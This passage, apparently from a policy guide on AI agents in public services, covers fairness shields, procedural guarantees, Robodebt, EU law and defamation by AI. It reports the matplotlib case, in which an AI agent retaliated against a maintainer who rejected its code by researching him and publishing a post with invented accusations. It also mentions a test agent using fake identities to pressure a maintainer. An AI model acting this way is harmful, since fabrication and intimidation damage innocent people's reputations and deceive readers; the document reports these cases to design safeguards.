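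An office also needs protection over more than one period. A static shield repeats the same plan each period, while a dynamic shield makes a new plan each time that accounts for past disparities. In tests with ten periods of 50 cases, dynamic shields kept both measures within the bound every time. Static shields met the bound on approval rates 96% of the time. The proof for static shields requires equal numbers from both groups in every period, which never happened in the tests.

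*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) replaces the sudden override with a random one. When a proposed decision would push the gap further from a chosen centre, an energy shield reverses it with a probability that grows with the gap. With one of the paper's functions, centred on zero, the shield would reverse about 5% of such decisions at a gap of 2 points, 27% at 5 points and 72% at 10 points.

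This gradual pressure gives energy shields both short-run and long-run guarantees. If each group's approval rate before shielding stays fixed, an operator who knows the rates can pick a function that makes the gap settle at a chosen value. If the rates drift, the guarantee weakens. In a simpler setting with one approval rate, the paper proves only that the average eventually stays within a range.

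The short-run guarantee is a high probability of staying within a tolerated range after an initial period. The general formula is very conservative. Suppose the smaller group makes up 40% of applicants, the shield's target is a gap of zero and the office tolerates 10 points either way. Under the formula, guaranteeing a 90% chance of being within that range at a given time takes about 29,500 cases, or nearly 15 months of the office's work. For early cases, the paper calculates the probabilities directly, which gives much tighter results.

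The 2026 study also compared the three methods on 18 combinations of dataset, trait and model. The older shields had a bound of 15 points, and the energy shields had the same short-run range plus a long-run target of at most 7.5 points. The table gives the averages after 500 cases.

| Shield | Final gap in approval rates | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.6 points | 24.7 of 500 |
| Static | 3.6 points | 23.5 of 500 |
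| Dynamic | 7.2 points | 5.9 of 500 |

The energy shields achieved the smallest gap but changed about four times as many decisions as the dynamic ones. At the same rates, an energy shield would change about 99 of the housing office's decisions a month, and a dynamic one about 24. The comparison doesn't show that energy shields are more efficient, because their target gap was smaller.

### Who pays for a balanced figure

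A shield can narrow a gap by approving more people in one group or by refusing more in the other. If the office applied the energy function described above to the 2,000 birthplace cases, the gap would settle at about 2.4 points. Each month, the shield would turn about 28 refusals of people born abroad into approvals, and about 50 approvals of people born in the country into refusals. Those 50 families would lose support because of a random draw, and the office could hardly give them a reason related to their applications.

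The office could let the shield change only refusals, or let it only send cases to a caseworker. Cano and colleagues suggest something similar for settings where people make the final decision, where the shield would adjust the AI's advice before an expert sees it. Either restriction would protect the 50 families, but the published guarantees would no longer apply, because they assume that the shield can change any decision.

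Even a shield that only approves people can help the wrong ones. Suppose the agent misreads foreign payslips in January and wrongly refuses 40 foreign-born families. To compensate, a dynamic shield approves 40 other foreign-born families in February whom the agent would have refused. The two-month figures balance, but the January families still have no support, and some of the February families may not have been eligible.

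A defender of shields could reply that a shield is meant to stop a disparity from growing, and that compensating individuals is a separate task. If the agent is still misreading payslips in February, many of its refusals that month are also wrong, and the shield prevents new harm by reversing them. The shield can also concentrate on borderline cases if the office sets a lower penalty for changing those decisions.

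The reply works only while the fault continues. If the office fixes the payslip error at the end of January, any approvals the shield adds after that compensate people who were not harmed. When the office finds a disparity, it should therefore reopen the earlier refusals before it lets a shield alter new decisions. In the birthplace example, reviewing all 400 refusals of people born abroad would take 200 hours at half an hour each, a little more than one caseworker's working month. When caseworkers correct a refusal, the office should also update the shield's totals, which reduces the pressure to favour later applicants.

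### Unknown traits and small groups

All these methods assume that the office knows which group each applicant belongs to. Many offices don't record ethnicity or disability, and applicants may prefer not to disclose them. Suppose 10% of the 2,000 applicants leave the question about birthplace blank, and the agent approves 112 of these 200. Among the rest, the approval rates are still 60% and 50%. Depending on who left the question blank, the true gap could be from 19 points against people born abroad to 1 point in their favour. The extremes are unlikely, but the office can't rule them out from its records.

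The office could instead guess people's groups from their names or addresses. Wrong guesses usually make a disparity look smaller, because they mix the groups. If the office misclassified 15% of each group at random, the 10-point gap would appear as about 7 points. Guessing also creates sensitive information about people who chose not to provide it.

A monitor needs less access to this information than a shield does. A separate team could hold the answers about birthplace, match them to decisions at the end of the month and publish only the totals, so the agent and the caseworkers would never see any applicant's answer. A shield needs each applicant's group at the time of the decision and treats applicants differently based on that group. This may be unlawful where the law forbids decisions based on ethnicity or sex.

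Small groups are a problem even when the records are complete. If a group has only 20 applicants a month, the office would need about 200 applicants from that group, or ten months of applications, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. A shield doesn't solve this problem. If a group's only member applies last, the group's approval rate will be either 0% or 100%, so neither decision can bring it within 10 points of another group's 55%. For a group that makes up 2% of applicants, the energy shield's general formula would require about 590,000 cases, or nearly 25 years of applications, to give the guarantee described above.

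For such groups, the office can read every refusal and run paired tests. In a paired test, staff copy a real application, change only the details that reveal the trait, such as the name and birthplace, and give both versions to the agent. The office can create as many pairs as it needs, regardless of the number of real applicants. It should run each version several times, because an agent can give different answers to the same file. A paired test can still miss a disparity that comes from other details, such as foreign payslips that the agent misreads.

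## Measuring procedural unfairness

Suppose the housing agent refuses two families whose incomes both exceed the limit. One receives a letter that states the limit, shows how the office calculated the family's income and gives a caseworker's phone number. The other learns only that its application was unsuccessful. Both decisions are correct, and a test for disparities in the decisions would find none, but the office has withheld a procedural guarantee from the second family.

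Procedural guarantees include the notice, reasons, hearing and appeal mentioned earlier, and also the same rules for people in the same position.

### Why a correct decision can wrong someone

Under the US Constitution, a government agency that takes away something important, such as medical cover, generally has to notify the person and let her respond. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argues that automated systems weaken both protections. Proper notice explains what the agency is deciding, what evidence supports its position and how it reaches decisions. This makes mistakes less likely, because people know things about their files that the agency doesn't. For example, an applicant for rent support may notice at once that the payslip in her file belongs to her sister.

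Citron describes a Colorado benefits system that required caseworkers to record whether a person seeking food stamps was a "beggar", although no federal or state policy called for the question. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so someone who lost her food stamps couldn't find out whether the answer had counted against her.

Research on procedural justice, which studies what makes people regard a process as fair, offers a reason to let people comment on a decision even if their comments don't make it more accurate. In an experiment by the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), some participants could comment on the goals for a task before the experimenter set them, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented afterwards rated the procedure as fairer than those who never commented did, even though it was too late to change the goals.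 Little was at stake in this experiment, but the result suggests that an office could make applicants feel heard while ignoring what they send. A satisfaction survey therefore can't replace a check on whether applicants' evidence affects decisions.

Critics of this emphasis on procedure can reply that applicants care more about accuracy and speed. A family a week from eviction may prefer a correct answer tomorrow to a hearing next month. Caseworkers also lose documents and misread payslips. *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, an article on automated decisions and human rights, acknowledges that criticisms of automation deserve full consideration but argues that they should rest on evidence and weigh machine failures against human ones. If the housing agent made mistakes in 4% of cases and answered in a day, while caseworkers made mistakes in 8% and took six weeks, sending every case back to a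 caseworker would harm more families than it helped.

This objection is convincing for approvals. In the birthplace example, the agent approved 1,120 of the month's 2,000 applications, and few of those families would want to wait for a hearing. The other 880 need a way to show that the agent was wrong, because the office may not discover an error without them. Some guarantees also cause little delay. Software can add reasons to every refusal letter in seconds, and the office can reserve hearings for families who ask. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article that Citron co-wrote, takes a similar position. It does not oppose modern technology in agencies, but argues that they should adopt tools only where these strengthen their legitimacy.

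### A measure for each guarantee

The table gives one measure for each guarantee, along with a problem that a good figure could hide.

| Guarantee | Measure | What a good figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Share of applicants who confirm that they received the office's letter before its deadline | They may not have understood what a reply would lead to |
| Usable reasons | Share of refusal letters with case-specific reasons | The reasons may be false |
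| True reasons | Share of refusals that become approvals when staff change the stated fact in a copy of the file | A second reason may have influenced the decision |
| A chance to answer | Share of test files in which a decisive new document changes the decision | Real documents may be harder to read |
| A person to appeal to | Share of applicants who reach a caseworker within two working days of first trying | The caseworker may simply repeat the agent's decision |
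| The same rules for like cases | Share of files that receive the same decision twice | Both decisions may be wrong |

A case-specific reason states the rule and the fact in the applicant's file that did not meet it. To check for one, reviewers can ask whether the same letter could be sent unchanged to another refused family. "Your income is above the limit" could be sent to hundreds of people, but "Your March payslips show $2,610 a month, and the limit is $2,400" would have to be rewritten for another family.

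A language model can write a specific and plausible reason that played no part in the decision. Staff can check for this by adapting the paired test described earlier, changing the stated fact in the copy so that it no longer justifies a refusal. If the letter gives an income of $2,610 as the reason and the agent still refuses at $2,200, something else contributed to the refusal. The letter may have omitted a second valid ground, which the applicant needed to know before she appealed, or the agent may have relied on something it should have ignored. If the agent still refused in 6 of 50 randomly chosen refusals after the stated fact was changed, about 106 of the month's 880 letters would probably have given an incomplete or false reason.

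It is also hard to tell whether the agent considered the evidence an applicant sent. A log may record that the agent opened a document, but not whether the document affected the decision. To test this, the office can take copies of refused files, add a document that should reverse the refusal, such as a corrected payslip, and count how often the decision changes. The test documents should resemble what applicants send, including sideways photographs and a payslip on the ninth page of an upload.

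Waiting times can look shorter than they are if the office counts only the people who got through. Suppose 100 refused applicants phone in a month. Sixty reach a caseworker, usually on the same day, and 40 give up. The median wait for completed calls is under a day, but that figure leaves out the other 40 callers. The office should measure each wait from the person's first attempt and record those who gave up as unanswered. It should also compare waiting times between groups, since a caller who needs an interpreter may wait longer.

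For the last measure, staff give the agent the same file twice. An agent that approved 56% of files at random would agree with itself about 51% of the time, so an agreement rate of 95% is less impressive than it sounds. Across 2,000 applications, 5% disagreement means that 100 families' results depended on which run counted. The office could send those cases to a caseworker.

Agreement alone doesn't show that the agent follows the right rules. Citron recommends that independent policy experts write a suite of invented test cases, with the expected outcome of each. An agency would run the suite before launch, during operation and whenever the policy changes. She also suggests adding cases over time, partly because a vendor that knows the existing ones could adjust its system to pass.

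### Robodebt

Australia's automated debt scheme, known as Robodebt, violated most of these guarantees between 2015 and 2019. It used fixed rules, not an AI agent, so it isn't evidence of how often agents make mistakes. But its failures were mainly in the procedure around the calculation, and an office that used an agent could repeat them.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme worked. The system took a benefit recipient's yearly pay from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. It then compared this average with the income she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the system inferred that she had under-reported her income, and she was invited to prove otherwise. If she didn't, the department demanded repayment.

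A hypothetical student has no work for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit, then stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no income while on the benefit. The system would average her yearly pay of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight and count that amount as undeclared income for each fortnight she was on the benefit. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the department would claim 13 × $500, or $6,500, and the scheme's 10% penalty would raise the demand to $7,150. She would actually owe nothing, because Australian law based the benefit on what a person earned in each fortnight.

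The overview of the Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the burden of proof changed. Before Robodebt, compliance officers individually reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the recipient and could require the employer to provide details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the inference themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

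From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many as it had previously reviewed in a year. It knew from pilots in 2015 that only about 40% of recipients made contact. Many of the letters concerned old benefits and went to addresses people had left, and when people didn't reply, the system used averaging. Some recipients replied and confirmed that the yearly total was correct, but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it. Staff had left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to force people to respond online. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those in the online scheme.

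Outside checks did not stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information", but the law required the information that was missing. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled a partner department while officials were preparing the scheme for Cabinet. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

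Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but continued averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General finally advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence.

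In its summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia says the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. The government recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them, but later refunded the money and cancelled the unpaid debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved a further $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of $3,800 each.

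The scheme would have scored almost perfectly on agreement between duplicate cases, because the same figures always produced the same debt, but reading a single notice would have shown that it failed the test for case-specific reasons. An office that reports only the consistency of its decisions could therefore miss a failure this large.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that automated decisions come with a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation on the department's website, and access to the business rules and algorithms for independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decision systems. Publishing the rules would have exposed Robodebt's averaging, but it would reveal less about the housing agent, because a language model can depart from its written instructions. Experts would also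 need the results of the tests described above.

### The legal minimum in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A public housing office would more likely rely on a law that authorises automation, which must include its own suitable safeguards.

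An office can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker sign each decision. The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 concerned a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) had argued in the United States that people need a meaningful opportunity to challenge decisions based on such scores. The European ruling concerned a score passed between two companies, but a court might apply similar reasoning to a housing office whose caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation from its agent.

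In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice described what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the GDPR's right of access entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator has to weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

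The housing office could prepare such an explanation with its test for true reasons. If the agent refuses an applicant with an income of $2,610 and consistently approves the same file with the income changed to $2,390, the office can tell her so. If the agent's answers at $2,390 vary from run to run, the office has no reliable explanation and should have a caseworker decide the application again.

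Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, it can apply when a human makes the final decision using the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, which include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, an agent is not automatically high-risk, so its classification depends on what the office uses it for. Article 86 doesn't give anyone a right to a new decision.

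Under the original Act, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus then postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less clear whether they also postponed Article 86. The article is in a section on remedies, outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which suggests that the original date stands. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems were also postponed. The housing office would be safer preparing explanations now than relying on the later date, especially since the GDPR already applies.

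### Why appeals alone mislead

A right to appeal helps the people who use it, but the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how often the agent is wrong. Suppose 44 of the 880 refused families appeal and the office overturns 22 refusals. A defender of the agent could say that only 2.5% of refusals were wrong, while a critic could point out that half of the appeals succeeded. Neither figure gives the error rate, because families choose whether to appeal. Those with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while others may not understand the letter or may be too busy looking for somewhere to live.

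To find the rest of the errors, the office has caseworkers check a random 100 of the 836 refusals that nobody appealed. They find 8 wrong. All figures are illustrative.

| | Refusals | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Not appealed, random check | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Not appealed, estimate for all | 836 | about 67 | 8% |
| All refusals, estimate | 880 | about 89 | 10% |

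Appeals therefore uncovered about a quarter of the errors. The estimate of 67 is uncertain, because another random 100 files would probably contain a different number of mistakes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15% of the unappealed refusals, or from 34 to 125 families. Even the lower figure exceeds the 22 errors found through appeals. At half an hour per file, the check takes 50 hours a month. If the office did not change the agent and the rate stayed at 8%, pooling four months of checks would narrow the interval to about 6% to 11%.

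Citron warns that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer is right, so the caseworkers should decide each file without seeing the agent's decision, as in the baseline sample. She recommends that officers explain in detail which computer-generated findings they relied on. The office can require such explanations in appeals, where the officer has to see the agent's decision.

A rise in appeals can be a good sign. Suppose the office makes its letters clearer, and the next month 88 families appeal instead of 44, with 40 succeeding instead of 22. If the agent still makes 89 wrongful refusals, the number left uncorrected falls from 67 to 49. An office that judged its agent by successful appeals would conclude that the agent had become almost twice as bad, and would have a reason to keep its letters vague.

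The office should also check a random sample of approvals, since families rarely appeal when they receive too much. Citron notes that agencies may correct only one kind of error. If a terrorist gets past a no-fly list, officials may examine the matching program, but they probably won't if the program wrongly flags a four-year-old. The housing office could make the same mistake by investigating every overpayment while relying on appeals to find wrongful refusals.

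When the office finds an error, it also has to decide how much to spend tracing the cause. In the United States, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a person is due. They weigh the person's interest and the likely benefit of the extra procedure against the government's interests, including cost. Citron objects that this comparison goes wrong for software if a court looks at one case at a time. An expert's analysis may be expensive, but once programmers fix the fault, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost.

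Suppose an expert would charge $20,000 to find out why the agent misreads some payslips, and a wrongly refused family loses $600 a month in support. If the fault causes 40 of the 67 hidden errors, those families together lose $24,000 in the first month, and the agent will wrongly refuse others the next month. Losses of that size could justify a fee that looks excessive for one family. Citron's argument is somewhat weaker for an agent than for ordinary software, because a new instruction that fixes the payslip problem could change the model's other decisions. The office would then have to pay to run its test cases again.

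After correcting the agent, the office should also reopen earlier refusals with the same cause, whether or not anyone appealed them, as it would after finding a disparity. It can then report how many it found and how many it has put right.

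## Limiting damage to people's reputations

The housing office can reverse a wrongful refusal, but if the agent writes something damaging about an applicant to her employer, correcting the office's file may not restore the employer's trust in her. Limits on this kind of harm therefore have to work mostly before a message is sent.

### Whose reputation a limit protects

Organisations usually use "reputational risk" to mean risk to their own standing, which they can track through press coverage, complaints and lawsuits. These are poor measures of the damage to people the agent writes about. Suppose that over a year the housing agent writes to 40 employers, each time wrongly hinting that an employee is dishonest. Each letter has one reader, and most of the employees never see the letter about them. No newspaper hears of the letters, so a rule that pauses the agent after three critical news stories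 would never take effect.

The office's interest in its own reputation can also conflict with the applicant's interests. A quick, specific correction helps the applicant but puts the office's mistake in writing, so an office that cared only about its reputation might send a vague correction or none. An anonymous operator has even less reason to protect anyone else, because it has no public reputation to lose.

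### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of four blog posts, describes what happened in February 2026 after he rejected a change from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw.

The agent had proposed a small speed improvement. Shambaugh had written up the task and set it aside for beginners, and the project required a human who understood the code to take part in every submission. He closed the agent's request and considered doing so routine. According to his first post about the incident, which Longterm Wiki has archived, the agent then went through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. It wrote a post that accused him of prejudice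 and hypocrisy, speculated that he felt threatened and insecure, and presented invented details as fact.

The agent put the roughly 1,100-word post on its own public blog. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the incident to 11 February. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, notes that the agent also replied to the closed request with a link to the attack. The agent later admitted that it "crossed a line" in a published apology, archived by Longterm Wiki, but it left the original post online.

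Nobody claimed the agent until mid-February, when its operator came forward anonymously, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes a social experiment in which the agent was to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the angry reaction to the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six more days, and the operator has not explained why.

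The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It describes the agent as a programming god and includes an instruction not to back down when it is right. It also contains a blunt rule against behaving badly towards people or leaking private information. If the file is genuine, that rule did not prevent the attack.

It remains unknown whether a person instructed the agent. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that it acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. According to activity records, the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The research and writing also happened too quickly for a person working by hand. But the operator could have sent it messages then, and no outsider has a full log or can verify the operator's statement. The percentages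 are therefore the judgement of one well-informed person who was also the target of the attack.

Shambaugh argues that whether the agent acted alone or its operator wanted the attack published matters less than many people think, since both possibilities are alarming. But the answer affects which limit to choose. A rule requiring human approval could have stopped an agent acting alone, but not an operator who wanted the attack published. Being able to trace the agent to its owner would have helped more against such an operator. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Incident Report* that an agent in one of its tests had used fake identities to pressure another maintainer into approving its code.

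### What courts have asked about AI statements

Some people have sued over false statements by AI systems. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over answers from its former chatbot, Bard, that he says included false accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the case proceed on 24 July 2026. She has not decided whether Google defamed him.

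Fault is a central issue. In the United States, a public figure generally has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, treats this as a new theory for proving actual malice. Adams called the theory sensational but declined to reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The chatbot's explanation is weak evidence on its own, because models can make up claims about their programming just as they can about people.

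German courts have focused on who counts as making the statement in an AI answer. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* describes the case of a doctor who had left his post as chief physician. When people searched for the reason, Google's AI Mode linked him to real criminal proceedings involving a different man. The doctor sent Google a detailed explanation in late August 2026, and in mid-September Google said it would do nothing. On 24 September, the Regional Court of Aachen ordered Google to stop spreading the answers, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The court had not yet heard from Google, which could still challenge the order.

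The Aachen court followed a Munich ruling from May, which held Google directly liable for AI summaries that linked two publishers to fraud. Google had argued that users could check the linked sources, but the Munich court found that the summaries contained new statements. Google later settled that case. A Berlin court took the opposite view in June, in a trademark dispute where the summary accurately repeated information from other websites. The court treated the summary as a new kind of search result. No higher German court has resolved the disagreement.

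The housing office would find it harder than a search company to argue that it was only passing on other people's words, because its agent writes letters in the office's name. A letter also doesn't have to reach the public to count as published, because "publication" in defamation law generally means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject.

### What determines the damage

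A statement can damage someone's reputation only if readers can link it to that person. A name is not always necessary, since a landlord will recognise "the tenant in flat 4". A name can also point to the wrong person. In Aachen, a reviewer who checked each fact separately could have found them all true. The same check would miss the error if the housing agent took a fraud finding from one Maria Silva's file and put it in a letter about another. The reviewer therefore has to confirm both that each fact is true and that it concerns the person the letter is about.

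The content matters too. A remark that an applicant "seems evasive" is harder to disprove than a false claim about a payslip, which an office can check against the payslip itself. True but private information can also ruin someone's standing, although the disclosure rules described earlier should already prevent agents from sharing it inappropriately.

Who reads a damaging claim often matters more than how many people read it. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to its complaint, reported in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after Google searches indicated that the company had settled a government lawsuit over deceptive sales. The government had never sued it. Such a claim can cost a company more if a few customers read it than if thousands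 of strangers do, and an applicant can lose her income even if her employer is the only reader.

Damage also grows the longer a claim stays available. James Keene, an author who served 17 months in prison for a marijuana-related offence, found that Google's AI summary described him as serving a life sentence for killing three women. World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗* reports his claim that he warned Google repeatedly, and that the statements could be found for at least two months. On 14 September 2026, a federal court in Illinois accepted two of Google's grounds for dismissal, rejected two others and allowed Keene to amend his complaint. Other publications can also add errors. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article with quotations he had never written. It later retracted the article and admitted that an AI tool had produced the quotations.

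A correction helps only if it reaches the people who read the original. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. People who had read his account or the full discussion were less likely to side with it. This is an informal count, and the groups may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a correction should appear on the same page as the claim. Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared, because he already knew how such agents worked and had time to write a detailed reply the same day.

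A vague correction can create a new misunderstanding. Ars Technica said in its retraction notice that the story had not met its standards. Shambaugh asked for the specific reason, because some readers had come to doubt the attack itself.

### Why an average hides the worst case

Suppose the housing agent sends 3,000 letters a month and reviewers score the reputational damage from each letter from 0 to 100. In January, 150 letters contain a slightly tactless remark, which scores 1. In February, no letters contain such remarks, but one wrongly accuses an applicant of fraud and she loses her job, which scores 100. The average score falls from 0.05 to 0.03, so February looks better than January.

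Multiplying severity by the number of readers would rank a trivial mistake on a web page with 500 readers (1 × 500 = 500) above the letter to the employer (100 × 1 = 100). The office should therefore report the worst case each month and the number of cases above a severity level chosen in advance, and a person should read every case above that level. Shambaugh notes that MJ Rathbun made no other attacks, so an average over all its posts and code submissions could have looked reassuring.

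### Comparing the limits

An operator can restrict what an agent publishes in several ways. The table considers how each might have worked in the matplotlib case.

| Limit | Likely effect in the matplotlib case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve anything published about a named person | Could have stopped the attack if the operator had read the draft and objected | Staff time; a cautious approver may block true criticism |
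| A delay before publication | Useful only if someone had read the draft during the delay | Urgent warnings arrive late |
| A cap on recipients | Useful only if it also banned public web pages, which anyone can read | Blocks useful notices to many people |
| A disclosed identity and a reachable operator | Would have given Shambaugh someone to ask for the post's removal | Exposes operators who have good reason to fear retaliation |
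| A tested route for correction | Could have led to a correction on the page itself | Staff time; people may use it to attack true statements |

Approval is the strongest of these measures against an agent acting alone, but it depends on the approver. An operator who habitually told the agent to respond without asking might have approved the attack without reading it. The approver should see the evidence for each claim beside the draft. Software should withhold the publishing function until the approval arrives, because an instruction in a personality file can't withhold it.

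Disclosure can tell people both that an author is an AI and who operates it. Shambaugh already knew that the author was an AI, which reassured him that he wasn't dealing with an obsessive person who might hurt him. But he had nobody to hold to account, so he wants rules that make agents identifiable, make operators liable and traceable, and require platforms to enforce both. Whether an operator is legally responsible is a separate question from whether people can reach them. A platform could protect vulnerable operators by keeping their names private and forwarding complaints to them.

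The Aachen case shows why an operator should test its process for correcting errors. The doctor had a way to complain and used it, but the false answers stayed up until a court intervened. The court said Google could have found the error by comparing its answer with the source websites. An operator can test its process by having staff report known errors, then measuring how many it corrects and how long it takes to notify the people who saw them.

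All of these limits can also suppress truthful criticism. Suppose a tenants' association uses an agent to publish the names of landlords who have left heating broken in winter. A nervous manager might refuse to approve any name that could bring a legal threat, and a landlord could use the correction route to keep an accurate report offline until spring. Search Engine Journal suggests that AI search companies might stop answering questions about private individuals and smaller companies in response to liability. That would prevent some false accusations but also hide true ones from people who need them.

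The association could delay and suppress fewer accurate warnings by asking the approver to judge only whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the claim concerns the right landlord. It could also set a deadline for each decision and leave a published report online, marked as disputed, while someone checks a complaint. It should record the reports it blocks and later check a sample for accuracy, because an operator that counts only harmful publications won't notice the accurate warnings it suppressed.

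### A letter about suspected fraud

Suppose an applicant's March payslip shows $2,100, but her bank statement shows $2,600 from the same employer. The housing agent drafts a letter to the employer that names her, says the office suspects her of submitting a false payslip, and asks what she really earns. The extra $500 reimbursed her travel costs.

The letter would be literally true, because the office does suspect her, but the employer would probably conclude that she is dishonest. He is the only reader, and he can dismiss her. He may also keep the letter in her personnel file, and a later correction sent to the payroll department may never reach him. The accusation already falls outside the agent's scope, but software that checked only the recipient would let the letter through.

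A cap on recipients would not help here, since one letter is enough to damage the applicant's reputation. Naming the office and a caseworker gives her someone to contact, but it also makes the accusation more believable. A delay of two working days would help if the office used it to ask her about the $500, because she could send her travel claim and settle the matter. However, a dishonest applicant could use the delay to prepare a false explanation.

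Human approval takes little staff time because such letters should be rare. If 20 of the month's 2,000 cases raised a suspicion of fraud and a caseworker spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take five hours. The office could set a hard limit that no message mentioning suspected fraud goes out without a named caseworker's approval. If a mistaken accusation still reached an employer, that caseworker should contact the person who read it, state exactly what was wrong, ask for the letter's removal from the personnel file and tell the applicant what the employer replied.

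In most cases the office doesn't need to mention fraud to the employer. A fixed form could ask him only to confirm the wages and any expenses he paid in March. This would reveal slightly more about her finances than a question about wages alone, but it would resolve the discrepancy without accusing her.

The limit should apply only to messages that leave the office. The agent still has to tell a caseworker about the mismatch and provide the applicant's name and both documents, so that someone can hear her explanation. If the employer turns out to have issued a false payslip, the caseworker needs to be able to report him by name to the authorities that investigate such cases.

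## Keeping responsibility with a named person or office

Requiring a named caseworker to approve every letter about suspected fraud protects applicants only if the caseworker reads the draft. An office can keep this rule for years while the agent makes the decisions in practice.

Suppose the housing agent decides 1,500 of the month's 2,000 applications itself and sends the other 500 to caseworkers with a recommended decision for each. Under the office's rules, caseworkers decide those 500. In the first month, they spend half an hour on each file, or 250 hours. A year later they spend four minutes on each, or about 33 hours. The rules haven't changed, but the agent now effectively decides most of these cases too. All figures are illustrative.

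Software design alone can lead caseworkers to accept an agent's recommendations. If accepting takes one click but rejecting requires a written paragraph, most people will accept. Caseworkers also lose the knowledge they need to disagree. Someone who no longer adds up payslips gets worse at it, and a new colleague may never learn. When a family complains, the caseworker can point to the agent's calculation, the manager can point to the caseworker's signature, and the vendor can point to the office's instructions.

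### No one to blame, or the wrong person

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. On this view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose how to act. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. A machine that changes its own rules during use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and makes an executive miss a meeting by leaving him waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

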